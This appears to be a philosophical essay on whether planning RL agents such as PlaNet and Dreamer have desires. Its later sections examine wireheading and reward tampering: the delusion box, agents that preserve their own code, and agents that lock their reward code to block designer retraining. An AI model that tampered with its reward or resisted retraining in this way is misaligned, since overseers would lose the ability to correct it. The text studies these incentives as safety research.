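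He also warns that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to behave in a goal-directed rather than habitual way. His account gives us a standard for saying that the trip to T1 went badly, but it doesn't follow that anything inside the agent represents reward as the thing to get.

That gap is the main weakness of the belief view. If the predictor supplies only the belief that T1 gives 4, the desire for reward must come from somewhere else, and PlaNet contains little else that could supply it. Its search totals the scores for each of 1,000 plans and keeps the best 100. If we call that sorting step the desire, it is a desire for high scores, whatever they measure, because the same step would maximize the output of any function that replaced the predictor. A defender can answer that the scores measure reward because training fitted them to reward.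 This seems right, but it tells us only what the belief is about and leaves the desire for reward unexplained.

"The agent wants reward" is also ambiguous. Haas says that reward is the intrinsic desirability of each state, and that it characterizes the agent's objective. On that reading, reward measures how much the agent should want T1 and is not a further thing the agent gets by going there. The reward hypothesis, which Abel and colleagues list among the dogmas of the field, is compatible with both readings.

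### Desires that training rewrites

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes puts the desires in the learned components. He imagines building a reward-maximizing agent out of two characters, DEDRA and a little demon. DEDRA makes decisions based on her desires but starts out with none, and the demon can edit them. The demon has access to the reward signal and to DEDRA's own estimate of how well she is fulfilling her desires, and it tries to make the two agree. If she has 10 points of desire for some scenario and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon edits her desires to shrink the difference. It doesn't understand the world or what her desires mean, so it uses rules of thumb, such as changing the desirability of whatever she is thinking about.

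In reinforcement learning terms, the reward predictor and the value function hold DEDRA's desires, and the demon is the training procedure. DEDRA and the demon together maximize reward, but DEDRA on her own pursues whatever her desires currently favor. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes claims that brain-like AI will be some variation on actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, the family Dreamer belongs to.

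Byrnes's picture fits the moment of choice well, since the predictor, not the environment, scores PlaNet's plans. The demon's rules of thumb also explain how proxies could arise. If a lamp is lit whenever the agent reaches T1, the demon may credit the lamp, and DEDRA will then want lit lamps although nobody rewarded them. Once training stops, the demon no longer operates, so a frozen PlaNet whose predictor still outputs 4 at T1 will keep going there indefinitely. Calling this a mistake that the agent will never correct doesn't help us predict where it goes.

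The picture has more trouble with final ends. Byrnes uses "desire" for everything that leads an agent to choose one option over another it is considering, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist a cigarette. A state with high value therefore counts as desired even if it is only a step toward something else. The grid-world agent that paced outside the zone around T1, for example, would desire to stand there. Byrnes accepts that the demon will leave DEDRA with conflicting desires. But the demon's editing doesn't show which desires are final ends, and listing those requires a further rule, such as counting only the reward predictor. Aronowitz would also count the way the agent divides up its states, and for a trained Dreamer we would have to look at the actor, which chooses actions by itself.

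A desire that changes to fit the facts is also odd. The demon lowers DEDRA's desire for T1 because T1 actually gives less. If a diner stops wanting to go to a restaurant after a bad meal, most of us would say she has learned something about the restaurant and still wants good meals.

Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he stopped preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually stopped him loving his children. So whether an edit to a person's desires is a loss seems to depend partly on what they want their future desires to be. PlaNet has no preferences about its future desires. Its model covers the simulated body it controls but not the procedure that trains it, so nothing in it could evaluate an edit as a loss or an improvement.

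### Evidence about something other than reward

The predictor may be a belief about something that reward only indicates. De Font-Reaulx's symposium talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) starts from a puzzle about people and animals. Whatever plays the part of reward in us should be simple enough for innate signals, such as the taste of high-calorie food, to carry it. It should also be what we ultimately try to achieve. But if we ultimately try to achieve the innate signals themselves, then science and love are only means to triggering them.

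One alternative makes reward depend on goals. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that animals don't receive points from their environment, as video game players do, so they have to work out for themselves how good their sensations are. They suggest that people form balance points for things like financial stability and moral worth, and that moving towards one is rewarding, as salt is for a salt-deprived rat. De Font-Reaulx objects that people learn many of their goals, but learning needs a target, and final goals were supposed to be that target.

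De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the reward signal, which updates the mind's estimates, from "basic value", which is what the estimates are about. He compares this with seeing how far away something is. The signal from the retina changes our representation of the distance, but we represent the distance, not the signal. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he adds that agents no more determine the value of an option than they determine its weight.

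The formal version starts from the standard model of reinforcement learning and replaces the reward function with a hidden parameter θ. This parameter fixes the basic value of each step, u_θ(s, a, s′), where s is a state, a an action and s′ the next state. The agent doesn't see the true parameter, θ*. After each step it receives an observation o, which can be an ordinary reward signal, with a probability that depends on θ:

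oₜ₊₁ ~ P(o | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ)

An ideal agent keeps a probability b(θ) for each hypothesis about basic value, revises it by Bayes' rule, and averages over the hypotheses to get a value for each state:

bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ) · bₜ(θ)

V̂(s) = Σ b(θ) · V*_θ(s), summed over all θ

V*_θ(s) is the value that state s would have if θ were true. The estimate converges on the true value if the agent's model of the signal is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading.

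Real learners rarely do this much calculation, so de Font-Reaulx also gives a condition under which an ordinary learning rule works. The agent treats the observation as if it were the reward and moves its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V̂(sₜ) ← V̂(sₜ) + α · [ oₜ₊₁ + γ·V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) ]

With a separate table entry for each state, the estimates converge if the signal is right on average about the basic value of every step:

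E[ oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ ] = u_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This rule estimates the value of whatever policy the agent is following, so its estimates reach the best possible values only if the policy also improves. In De Font-Reaulx's example of the condition failing, basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so the estimates settle on the wrong values however much the agent eats.

To apply this at the junction, suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that T1 is worth 4 and a 10% chance that it is worth 1. The signal shows the true worth 80% of the time and the other figure 20%. T2 is certainly worth 2. The agent then receives a reward of 1 at T1 on several visits in a row. The last column shows an ordinary predictor that starts at 4 and moves halfway to each new reward.

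| Rewards of 1 received | Estimate that weighs the evidence | Ordinary predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.08 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

The Bayesian agent needs three visits before it prefers T2, and the ordinary predictor needs two, but the difference over a long run matters more. If T1 is really worth 4, the average signal is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4, and a predictor fitted to the signal will settle around 3.4. The Bayesian agent corrects for the signal's known errors, so its estimate ends up near 4. The difference grows if the agent learns that the sensor at T1 has broken and returns 4 or 1 at random. The signal then carries no information, so the Bayesian estimate stays where it was, for example at 3.7, while the ordinary predictor keeps following the recorded numbers.

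PlaNet and Dreamer behave like the ordinary predictor. They have no hypotheses about a quantity behind the reward and no model of how the reward could be wrong. When the signal is right on average, their predictors estimate both reward and basic value, so no behavior could show which of the two the predictors are about. When the signal is wrong, they follow it. Everitt and Hutter's proposed value-learning agents, which use the reward signal to learn a utility function, fit the evidence view much better.

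The puzzle that motivates the evidence view also does not arise for artificial agents, because a designer writes the code that returns the reward. We could treat the designer's intention as θ*, the quantity the agent is supposed to estimate, but that quantity would then exist in the designer's mind.

The evidence view also has a difficulty, even when applied to people. In a forum comment on a related idea, David Lorell asks what the "real values" are that reward is evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a scalar that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and he denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. His example is Kurt, who optimizes for holiness and whose psychology we can explain even if nothing is holy. That is a fair reply about explanation, but the convergence result requires a true θ* for the estimates to converge on.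 If nothing in the world makes one estimate of holiness more accurate than another, Kurt's reward signals cannot be good or bad evidence of it, and he does not discover anything about holiness when he changes his mind.

De Font-Reaulx also concludes that nothing has final or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state tracks the same quantity, expected basic value. If he is right, the question of whether the agent wants T1 for its own sake is badly formed.

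### Desire as treating something as a reward

Tim Schroeder, first alone and then with Nomy Arpaly, developed the reward theory of desire, which holds that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. They define a reward as whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. As Pober explains the theory, the brain's reward system constantly computes the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects next, and learns from the difference. If a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets cheese with a reward value of 1, the difference is 1, and the sound becomes a sign of something good. A standing desire for cheese, which Pober compares to a light bulb that a switch can turn on, is a lasting feature of the system's wiring that makes representing cheese help produce a learning signal.

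In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan concludes that desire depends on learning signals rather than on action or pleasure, and that machines with an actor and a critic can plausibly have desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees, who gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on. Tan uses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, creatures that cannot move but hope for sun, to show that something can be rewarding without making any action more likely. As evidence against defining desire by pleasure, Tan cites a 1991 study in which heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they rated as worthless, though they wouldn't do it for saline.

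Dreamer has an actor and a critic, so we can look for the part that treats T1 as a reward. When Dreamer learns in imagination, the simplest form of its learning signal for one step is

δ = r̂ + γ·v(next state) − v(current state)

In a brain, the first term would be the reward received. In Dreamer, r̂ is the output of the reward head, and the critic supplies both values v. An imagined arrival at T1 makes the actor more likely to go there because the reward head outputs a high number. If we set the head's output at T1 to zero and let the critic adjust, imagined arrivals there would no longer reinforce anything. So on the reward theory, the reward head is the part of Dreamer that treats T1 as a reward.

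Arpaly and Schroeder would probably resist this. They argue that a prediction can't be a desire, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. They place desires in received reward, which on their account can't be wrong about how much reward the organism is getting because it constitutes that reward. Dreamer's reward head has features of both predictions and desires. It can be wrong about what the environment will return, so it is a prediction. But it can't be wrong about how strongly an imagined visit to T1 reinforces the actor, because its own output provides the reinforcement. The clearest example is Dreamer 4, whose reward head stayed fixed while the policy trained in imagination.

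PlaNet is harder to classify because it has no actor or critic and its actions are never reinforced. Recorded rewards only correct its predictions. Tan describes the relevant kind of learning as a strengthening of dispositions that makes a system better able to get whatever strengthened them. Raising PlaNet's predicted reward at T1 does make it more disposed to go there, which may be close enough to count. A trained Dreamer whose reward head has been removed is more like the man with the radios. It still heads for T1, but getting there would produce no learning signal.

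We also have to decide where the agent ends. In an animal, the machinery that makes sugar rewarding is inside the body. In most reinforcement learning, the code that makes T1 rewarding belongs to the environment. If we count that code as part of the agent, the reward theory has the surprising implication that the designer's cut to T1's reward changes how much the agent wants T1 before the agent has visited T1 or changed in any other way.

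Pober's case of Homer has the same structure. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. His reward system predicted a reward that did not come. On the original theory, Homer had not wanted a Milky Way for years, but falsely believed that the bar would give him a taste he did want. Pober disagrees, and thinks Homer very much wanted the bar until he bit into it.

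Pober therefore ties desire to expected reward instead of received reward. A desire has to make someone try to get a thing, so it has to be active before they have it, but received reward comes only when the thing arrives. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned to get apple juice by pressing a lever when a light came on. The learning signal appeared at first when the juice arrived and later when the light came on. Pober identifies the desire for juice with the system's readiness to respond in this way to signs of juice. On this view, we want what our reward system expects to be rewarding, even if it turns out not to be.

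This revision is a better fit for agents with a world model than for model-free ones. Pober requires a real link in the system between the sign and what it is a sign of. When Dreamer imagines standing one square from T1, its model can continue the rollout to T1, so the link exists. A model-free agent has only a value of 4 for that square, and nothing connects that number to T1 rather than to any other reward.

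The revision also matters for agents whose planning favors overestimates. Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that an addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward than the drug brings. Arpaly and Schroeder consider this a faulty prediction, not a desire. On their view, addictive behavior doesn't come from the addict's intrinsic desires, which can reduce the addict's responsibility for it. On Pober's theory, the prediction is the desire. A planner that keeps choosing an overrated plan is therefore misinformed on Arpaly and Schroeder's view, but on Pober's it wants something worthless.

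Pober has to separate the reward system's expectations from ordinary beliefs about what will be rewarding, since people can have one without the other. His second character, Marge, firmly believes that she will hate frog legs, whereas Homer's expectation shows in his watering mouth. PlaNet has only one number, its predicted reward, so we can't check whether two kinds of expectation agree. This makes it hard to identify in PlaNet the feature that, on Pober's theory, makes an expectation a desire.

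### Acting for reasons

Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* claims that forward search can amount to acting for reasons, and this is easy to apply to PlaNet. At the junction, PlaNet heads for T1 because its model represents that these actions lead to T1 and that T1 gives a reward of 4. If either representation changed, its next search could produce a different choice. This dependence is much of what we require of a person's reasons, and neither a trained Dreamer nor a heart has anything like it when it acts.

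This shows that the predictor contributes to a reason, but not whether it does so as a belief or a desire. A person's reason for going to a restaurant can be "the food is excellent" or "I want excellent food", and most reasons involve both. To identify the agent's goals, we have to return to Butlin's earlier argument that they come from its history of learning.

A system's learning history can determine whether it counts as an agent. Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by the programmer is not enough for agency, because no learning is involved. A system that runs PlaNet's search on the true simulator would therefore not be an agent, even where it performs almost identically to PlaNet. An agent that has stopped learning still counts, because its past learning explains what it does. A system that learned only to copy another agent's choices does not count, even if it makes the same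 choices. Dreamer 4's policy would therefore not be an agent after learning to imitate human players, and it might become one only when training in imagination began.

In that last phase, the feedback that shaped Dreamer 4's policy was predicted reward. If goals come from the feedback that a learning process promotes, it is unclear whether this policy's goal is to accomplish the task or to get a high score from its reward head. Butlin wrote about systems that receive their rewards from the environment, so his account gives a clear answer for R-Max but an uncertain one for Dreamer 4.

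Butlin's historical account and Byrnes's picture differ on an agent whose predictor tracks the lamp. On Butlin's account, the agent fails by its own standard when it walks to a lit lamp somewhere other than T1, because training promoted reward, which came from T1. On Byrnes's picture, DEDRA would be getting what she wants in that case.

### Whether any of this amounts to desire

We can predict PlaNet's next action from its code and weights without mentioning beliefs or desires. Someone could therefore reject all of these views and say that a reward predictor is only a number in a program. But we could also predict an animal's actions without mentioning beliefs or desires if we understood its brain completely, and few people would conclude that the animal wants nothing.

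A better argument is that PlaNet has no interests. Nothing goes well or badly for it when it reaches T1, so it has no reason to want T1. In his talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin discusses a similar claim about experiences that feel good or bad. The claim is that only living systems that maintain themselves have the interests these experiences require. Butlin replies that animals also have good and bad experiences about events outside themselves, such as reproduction, and that a nonliving system could replicate the internal processes behind them. He adds that conscious experience depends on internal features.

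The reply applies to desire only if desire also depends on what happens inside a system. Neither the reply nor any experiment on PlaNet would persuade someone who thinks that wanting requires a life that can go better or worse.

Butlin's talk also separates states that evaluate something from states that merely cause behavior. An evaluative state, he says, picks out something present or imagined, such as an action or a situation, and motivates an action that makes sense only if that thing is good or bad. He suggests that it acts as an input to further thinking. By contrast, a person conditioned to turn left at every junction does so without evaluating anything. He considers AlphaGo's value network, which evaluates possible future positions and so makes moves more or less likely. He doubts that the outputs of DQN, a model-free game player, qualify, because they come at the end of the evaluation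 and are more like feelings of motivation.

By these conditions, PlaNet's reward predictor looks evaluative, since it scores imagined situations and the search uses the scores. A trained Dreamer resembles the person who turns left. The conditions are meant for conscious experience, and meeting them doesn't show that PlaNet is conscious or wants anything. But they do distinguish two agents that might take the same route to T1, and we would overlook that difference if we simply denied that either agent has desires.

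### The two targets under each view

Each view has to describe the agent at two moments. In the first, the designer has cut T1's reward to 1, but the predictor still outputs 4. In the second, training has corrected the predictor, and the agent goes to T2. The table assumes an agent like PlaNet, except that for the two reward theories we must also treat its predictions as part of a reward system.

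| View | Before the correction | After the correction | What the correction was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about reward | Wants reward, wrongly expects 4 at T1 | Wants reward, knows where it is | Learning a fact |
| Byrnes | Wants T1 more than T2, and gets what it wants | Wants T2 more than T1 | A change of ends |
| De Font-Reaulx | Wants basic value, estimates T1 at 4 | Wants basic value, estimates T1 at 1 | Learning, if the new reward is good evidence |
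| Arpaly and Schroeder, with the reward code inside the agent | Already wants T2 more than T1, but expects the opposite | Wants T2 more than T1, and expects it | Learning a fact |
| Pober | Wants T1 more than T2 | Wants T2 more than T1 | A change of desire |
| Butlin's account of goals | Aims at greater reward and falls short | Aims at greater reward and succeeds | Learning a fact |
| No desires | Goes to T1 | Goes to T2 | A changed number |

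De Font-Reaulx says that basic value never changes, so his view needs an extra step here. If a visit to T1 is the same step before and after the cut, a signal of 4 before and 1 after cannot both be right on average about that step's basic value. Either the early rewards were misleading, or the late ones are, or T1 has changed in a way the agent cannot see, as when food spoils. If the early rewards were misleading or T1 has changed, the agent learns by revising its prediction. If the designer merely changed the number, bad evidence may have moved the agent away from the better target.

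All of these views predict the same two trips. They differ over what stays fixed while the agent changes. When a diner gives up a restaurant after a bad meal, we say she learned a fact, because she wanted good food before and after, and that desire explains the switch. If she had given it up because she no longer cared about food, we would say her ends had changed. PlaNet has nothing that corresponds to the desire for good food except the procedure that trains it and the rule that picks the highest score. The correction therefore looks like learning if we count the training procedure as part of the agent, and like a change of ends if we don't.

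An agent that kept its beliefs separate from its desires would be easier to judge. Suppose its world model predicts that T1 holds two units of charge, and a separate fixed function multiplies the charge by 2 to get a score of 4. If the agent finds that T1 now holds half a unit, the score drops to 1 with the function unchanged, so the agent has learned a fact. If the designer instead changes the multiplier to 0.5, the agent still predicts two units but scores T1 at 1, so its ends have changed. PlaNet's reward predictor would move from 4 to 1 in both cases.

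## Considering agents that could alter their reward or their predictor

The views in the previous section agree about the two targets partly because the agent there can only walk to T1 or T2 and can't change the code that rewards it. Suppose the agent at the junction could also walk to a panel and rewrite that code so that it returns 10 wherever the agent stands. An agent that wants the environment's reward would go to the panel. An agent that wants to be at T1 would go to T1, and so would an agent that treats reward as evidence of what is worth doing, provided it understands that rewritten code is no longer good evidence. These predictions differ only if the agent's world model represents the panel and what the panel does.

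*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, such as using the panel, from the more familiar problem of reward hacking. In reward hacking, the reward code measures what it was written to measure, but this is a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement. If the code rewards a lit lamp, an agent that lights the lamp and ignores T1 is reward hacking, while one that rewrites the code is wireheading.

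### A device that falsifies the input

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes. The paper's agents are based on AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives each one a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. In the reinforcement-learning version, the agent's utility is a reward between 0 and 1 that is part of each observation. Because the agent predicts its next observation, its model includes a reward predictor.

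Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If the agent programs the box to output 1 at every step, it expects at least P per step. If it doesn't, it expects at most

P·r̄ + (1 − P)·1

which generously assumes perfect rewards in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly needs to be 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made the agent as sure as the argument requires.

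They make similar arguments about three other agents. One has a fixed goal, which it counts as reached when its observations pass a certain test, and it uses the box to produce passing observations sooner. Another tries to predict its next observation and uses the box to make its observations predictable. The third, which seeks knowledge, is the only agent that doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. So replacing an agent's reward signal with a goal doesn't prevent this behavior if the goal is a test of what the agent observes.

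Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Once the box outputs 1 at every step, the reward maximizer can lose reward only by losing the program that keeps the box running. In their worked case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that sets the box to output 0. The best reward maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to preserve its own code. An observer judging by behavior alone would wrongly conclude that survival is the reward maximizer's final end.

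The paper argues for these results but does not present them as theorems. They also start from an agent whose utility is the signal by definition. They describe what such an agent would do if it understood the box, but not whether training a program on rewards produces one.

### Utility computed from the modeled world

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) raised a similar worry. In Hibbard's summary, agents with human-designed rewards will change their surroundings to collect those rewards without doing what the designers intended. An agent could instead compute its own utility from its whole history of actions and observations, which Dewey called observation-utility maximization. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a utility function can rule out falsified input in principle. If some fixed way of acting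 reliably completes the task, the function can give utility only to histories in which the agent acted that way, though a designer who knew the right actions could simply program them.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment, q, from its history h. It then averages the utility of the model's possible hidden histories, z:

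u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all z

Suppose being at T1 is worth 4, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is there, so its expected utility is 0.4. If it tapes a picture of T1 over its camera, the camera will show T1 wherever the agent is. The image is then no evidence of the agent's location, so the probability and the utility stay the same. If the agent instead walks to T1 with a clear camera, the probability might rise to 95% and the utility to 3.8. The calculation works only because the model takes into account that the agent taped up the picture, and Hibbard insists that the utility function depend on actions as well as observations. He uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing.

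Hibbard supports the proposal with worked examples and doesn't claim a general proof. The designer also has to describe the things that matter before the agent has learned its model, for instance by giving a person's name, address and photograph, and hope that something in the model will match. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the model must be accurate, though he thinks an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, much as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

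PlaNet looks a little like Hibbard's agent because it also scores modeled states. But Hibbard's designer specifies the scoring function, whereas PlaNet learns it from recorded rewards. If PlaNet ever used the panel, its records would pair rewards of 10 with latent states in which the code had been rewritten, and in the next round of training the predictor would be trained to score those states highly.

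### Scoring the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues study these incentives with causal diagrams. Each action, state, reward function and reward is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first can influence the second. The agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of its actions to a reward. Even then, it may not have one.

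An ordinary reward maximizer's actions can affect its reward by changing the next state, as the designer intends, or by changing the later reward function, which is tampering. In the paper's example, a small grid contains rocks, diamonds, a goal area, a user and two tiles. The reward function should give 1 for each diamond in the goal area and −1 for each rock, but it starts with these values reversed. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. Stepping on one tile switches the reward for rocks between −1 and 1, and stepping on the other does the same for diamonds. An optimal reward maximizer sets both rewards to 1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

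Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an agent score its simulated futures with the reward function it has now. If θₜ is the reward function in force at step t, and the agent is planning at step k, the two kinds of agent add up

ordinary agent: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

agent that uses its present function: Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

The second sum removes the arrow from the later reward function to the score, so the agent gains nothing by making the later function more generous. But the later function may still affect the score indirectly, because it influences the agent's later actions and therefore the later states, which the present function also scores. An agent that anticipates this has a reason to keep its present function. In the grid, it avoids both the user and the tiles and gathers rocks, the opposite of what the designer wanted.

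Everitt and colleagues call that agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the reversal of plans after a change of reward function. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function will determine all its later actions. This breaks the longer chain, so the agent has no reason to protect the function or change it. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, who corrects its reward function, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

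These results hold only if the reward function scores states of the world, not later versions of itself, and affects the world only through what the agent does. If people can see the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The claim that an anticipating agent wants only to preserve its function also requires that the function carry no information about how the world will behave.

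An agent can also treat the reward function as unknown and learn about it. In the design that Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function and uses what the user provides as evidence about it. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as it can. It ignores sources that it knows are unreliable. But the designer has to specify how the evidence relates to the intended function, because the agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn that relation from data.

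### Whether past data can separate the outcome from the signal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. A large reward might mean that the designers were pleased by something in the world, or by the sending of the reward itself. They argue that no observation can refute the second reading. If the designers object, the agent receives their objection as a low reward, which fits both readings.

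The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. So far, the agent's rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. To find out which one it should raise, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. It then receives a reward of 1 while the box shows something else, so it concludes that its reward follows the number in front of the camera and works to keep a 1 there forever.

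Even an agent that thinks the camera reading unlikely may expect to gain from running the test. Suppose the box shows 0.7 on average, the agent gives the camera reading a probability of 1%, and running the test loses the agent at most one step's reward, or 0.7. If the camera reading is right, the agent can gain 0.3 on every later step. Over 1,000 steps the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.3 × 999, or 3, which is well above the possible loss. Over 100 steps it is about 0.3, which is below it. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as one way to avoid the problem.

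Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a person does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. Such an agent probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
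4. An experiment to separate that hypothesis from the intended one is possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible.

The assumptions about achievements and games concern how much control the agent could gain over its reward, and they matter more for how dangerous it is than for what it pursues. Cohen accepts that some agents would not satisfy all the other assumptions. A program that has only seen chessboards would probably model reward as coming from winning at chess, because a world that contains only a chessboard is much simpler than one that also contains a computer simulating it. PlaNet is also an exception, since its search never considers what it would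 learn from an action.

An agent can also understand that wireheading would test its world models and still decline to try it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each action by the worst of the world models it finds plausible. A standard Bayesian agent would gain from trying wireheading to see which model is right. The pessimistic agent would expect little from trying it, because in one plausible model its operators would be dissatisfied and give a low reward. The paper offers this as a motivation for pessimism and doesn't claim to settle the matter.

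The experiment with the paper is less decisive for an agent that takes reward as evidence of something else, as de Font-Reaulx thinks people do. That agent can attribute the reward of 1 to the paper blocking the camera, just as someone who tapes a picture over a thermometer doesn't conclude that the room has warmed up. PlaNet and Dreamer can't reason this way, because their predictors are trained only to match the recorded rewards.

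### How strong a pull towards the signal would be

Ring and Orseau define an agent that maximizes its reward signal, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced learner would come to do the same. Steve Byrnes and Alex Turner both doubt that training usually produces such an agent.

In Byrnes's picture of DEDRA and the demon, credit for a reward goes to whatever the agent had in mind when the reward arrived. An agent walking up to T1 will mostly have T1 in mind, and may not know that a reward signal exists. Byrnes therefore thinks training is more likely to produce a weak desire for the signal, one among many, than a desire that overrides the rest.

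A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the predictor adds one score for being at T1 to another for the reward signal reading 4. If the agent learns about T1 first, the score for T1 rises to 4. When the agent later notices the signal, the prediction at T1 is already correct, so the signal's score stays at 0. If the agent had noticed both from the start, each score would be about 2. In that case, a lever that produced the signal without the target would attract the agent half as much as T1 does.

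This changes if the agent pulls the lever repeatedly. Each pull gives a reward of 4 without T1, so training raises the signal's score. At T1 the two scores now add up to more than 4, so training lowers both. The only pair of scores that fits both situations is 4 for the signal and 0 for T1. The signal attracts the agent only weakly at first but ends up as the only thing that does, much as someone may be only mildly interested in a drug after first trying it but may want nothing else after long use.

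Much therefore depends on whether the agent tries the lever, and Byrnes and Cohen start from different agents. Cohen's agent is uncertain what its goal is and tests its hypotheses to find out. Byrnes's agent, DEDRA, already wants T1, so a lever that produces a signal without T1 gives her nothing she wants, apart from satisfying any curiosity her designer has given her. She could still try the lever through random exploration.

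Turner argued in 2022 that a trained policy does not optimize reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so a policy might learn to seek out coins without representing reward. He later limited the claim to model-free methods, which excludes PlaNet because it plans using predicted reward. A trained Dreamer is harder to classify, because its actor chooses actions without using the reward predictor and in that respect resembles the policies Turner had in mind.

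Cohen's essay answers this line of argument with an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to work out where reward comes from in each game and act on that. His opponents replied that people do this by starting with expectations about what counts as success and revising them. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, asking what causes success is asking what causes reward. He thinks an agent that found this strategy useful in games would discover that it works elsewhere too.

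His example shows fairly convincingly that a versatile agent needs a model of what produces reward, but it is less convincing about the agent's ends. A player who discovers that coins raise the score has learned where points come from, but may have no interest in editing the score in the console's memory. Cohen's opponents also pointed out that people don't devote their lives to maximizing dopamine. Cohen replied that people have innate drives as well as learned ones, so their behavior is weak evidence about an agent trained only by reward. That seems right, which means the most familiar evidence doesn't help answer the question about artificial agents.

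### Protecting the predictor or seeking reward

An agent that seeks reward and an agent that protects its current predictor can behave alike for a long time. Suppose the agent will make two trips from the junction, where T1 gives 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent knows that before the second trip, the designer will change the reward code and retrain the predictor to match. It can lock the code beforehand, which prevents both the change and the retraining but subtracts 0.5 from its score. The discount factor is 1. The table compares two possible changes, and each cell gives the agent's score for leaving the code alone and for locking it.

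| Agent | T1 will drop from 4 to 1 | T2 will rise from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the reward it will receive | 4 + 2 = 6 or 7.5: locks | 4 + 6 = 10 or 7.5: leaves it |
| Uses its present predictor and foresees the retraining | 4 + 2 = 6 or 7.5: locks | 4 + 2 = 6 or 7.5: locks |
| Uses its present predictor and ignores the retraining | 4 + 4 = 8 or 7.5: leaves it | 4 + 4 = 8 or 7.5: leaves it |

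The reward seeker and the agent that protects its predictor both lock the code in response to the cut to T1, so only the increase at T2 distinguishes them. The reward seeker welcomes the increase, but the other agent, judging by its present predictor, expects its retrained self to waste the second trip on a target worth 2. A direct learner would respond differently from both. If it trusted the designer, it might give something up to hear about either change early.

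How an agent responds to expected retraining is also a direct test of whether its predictor is a belief about reward or a desire. Suppose the agent expects that training on accurate records will lower the predictor's output for T1 from 4 to 1. If the 4 is a belief, the agent should lower it at once, just as someone who knows that a careful recount will find ten eggs already believes there are ten. But if the 4 is a desire to be at T1, the forecast gives the agent no reason to want T1 less, and some reason to prevent the training.

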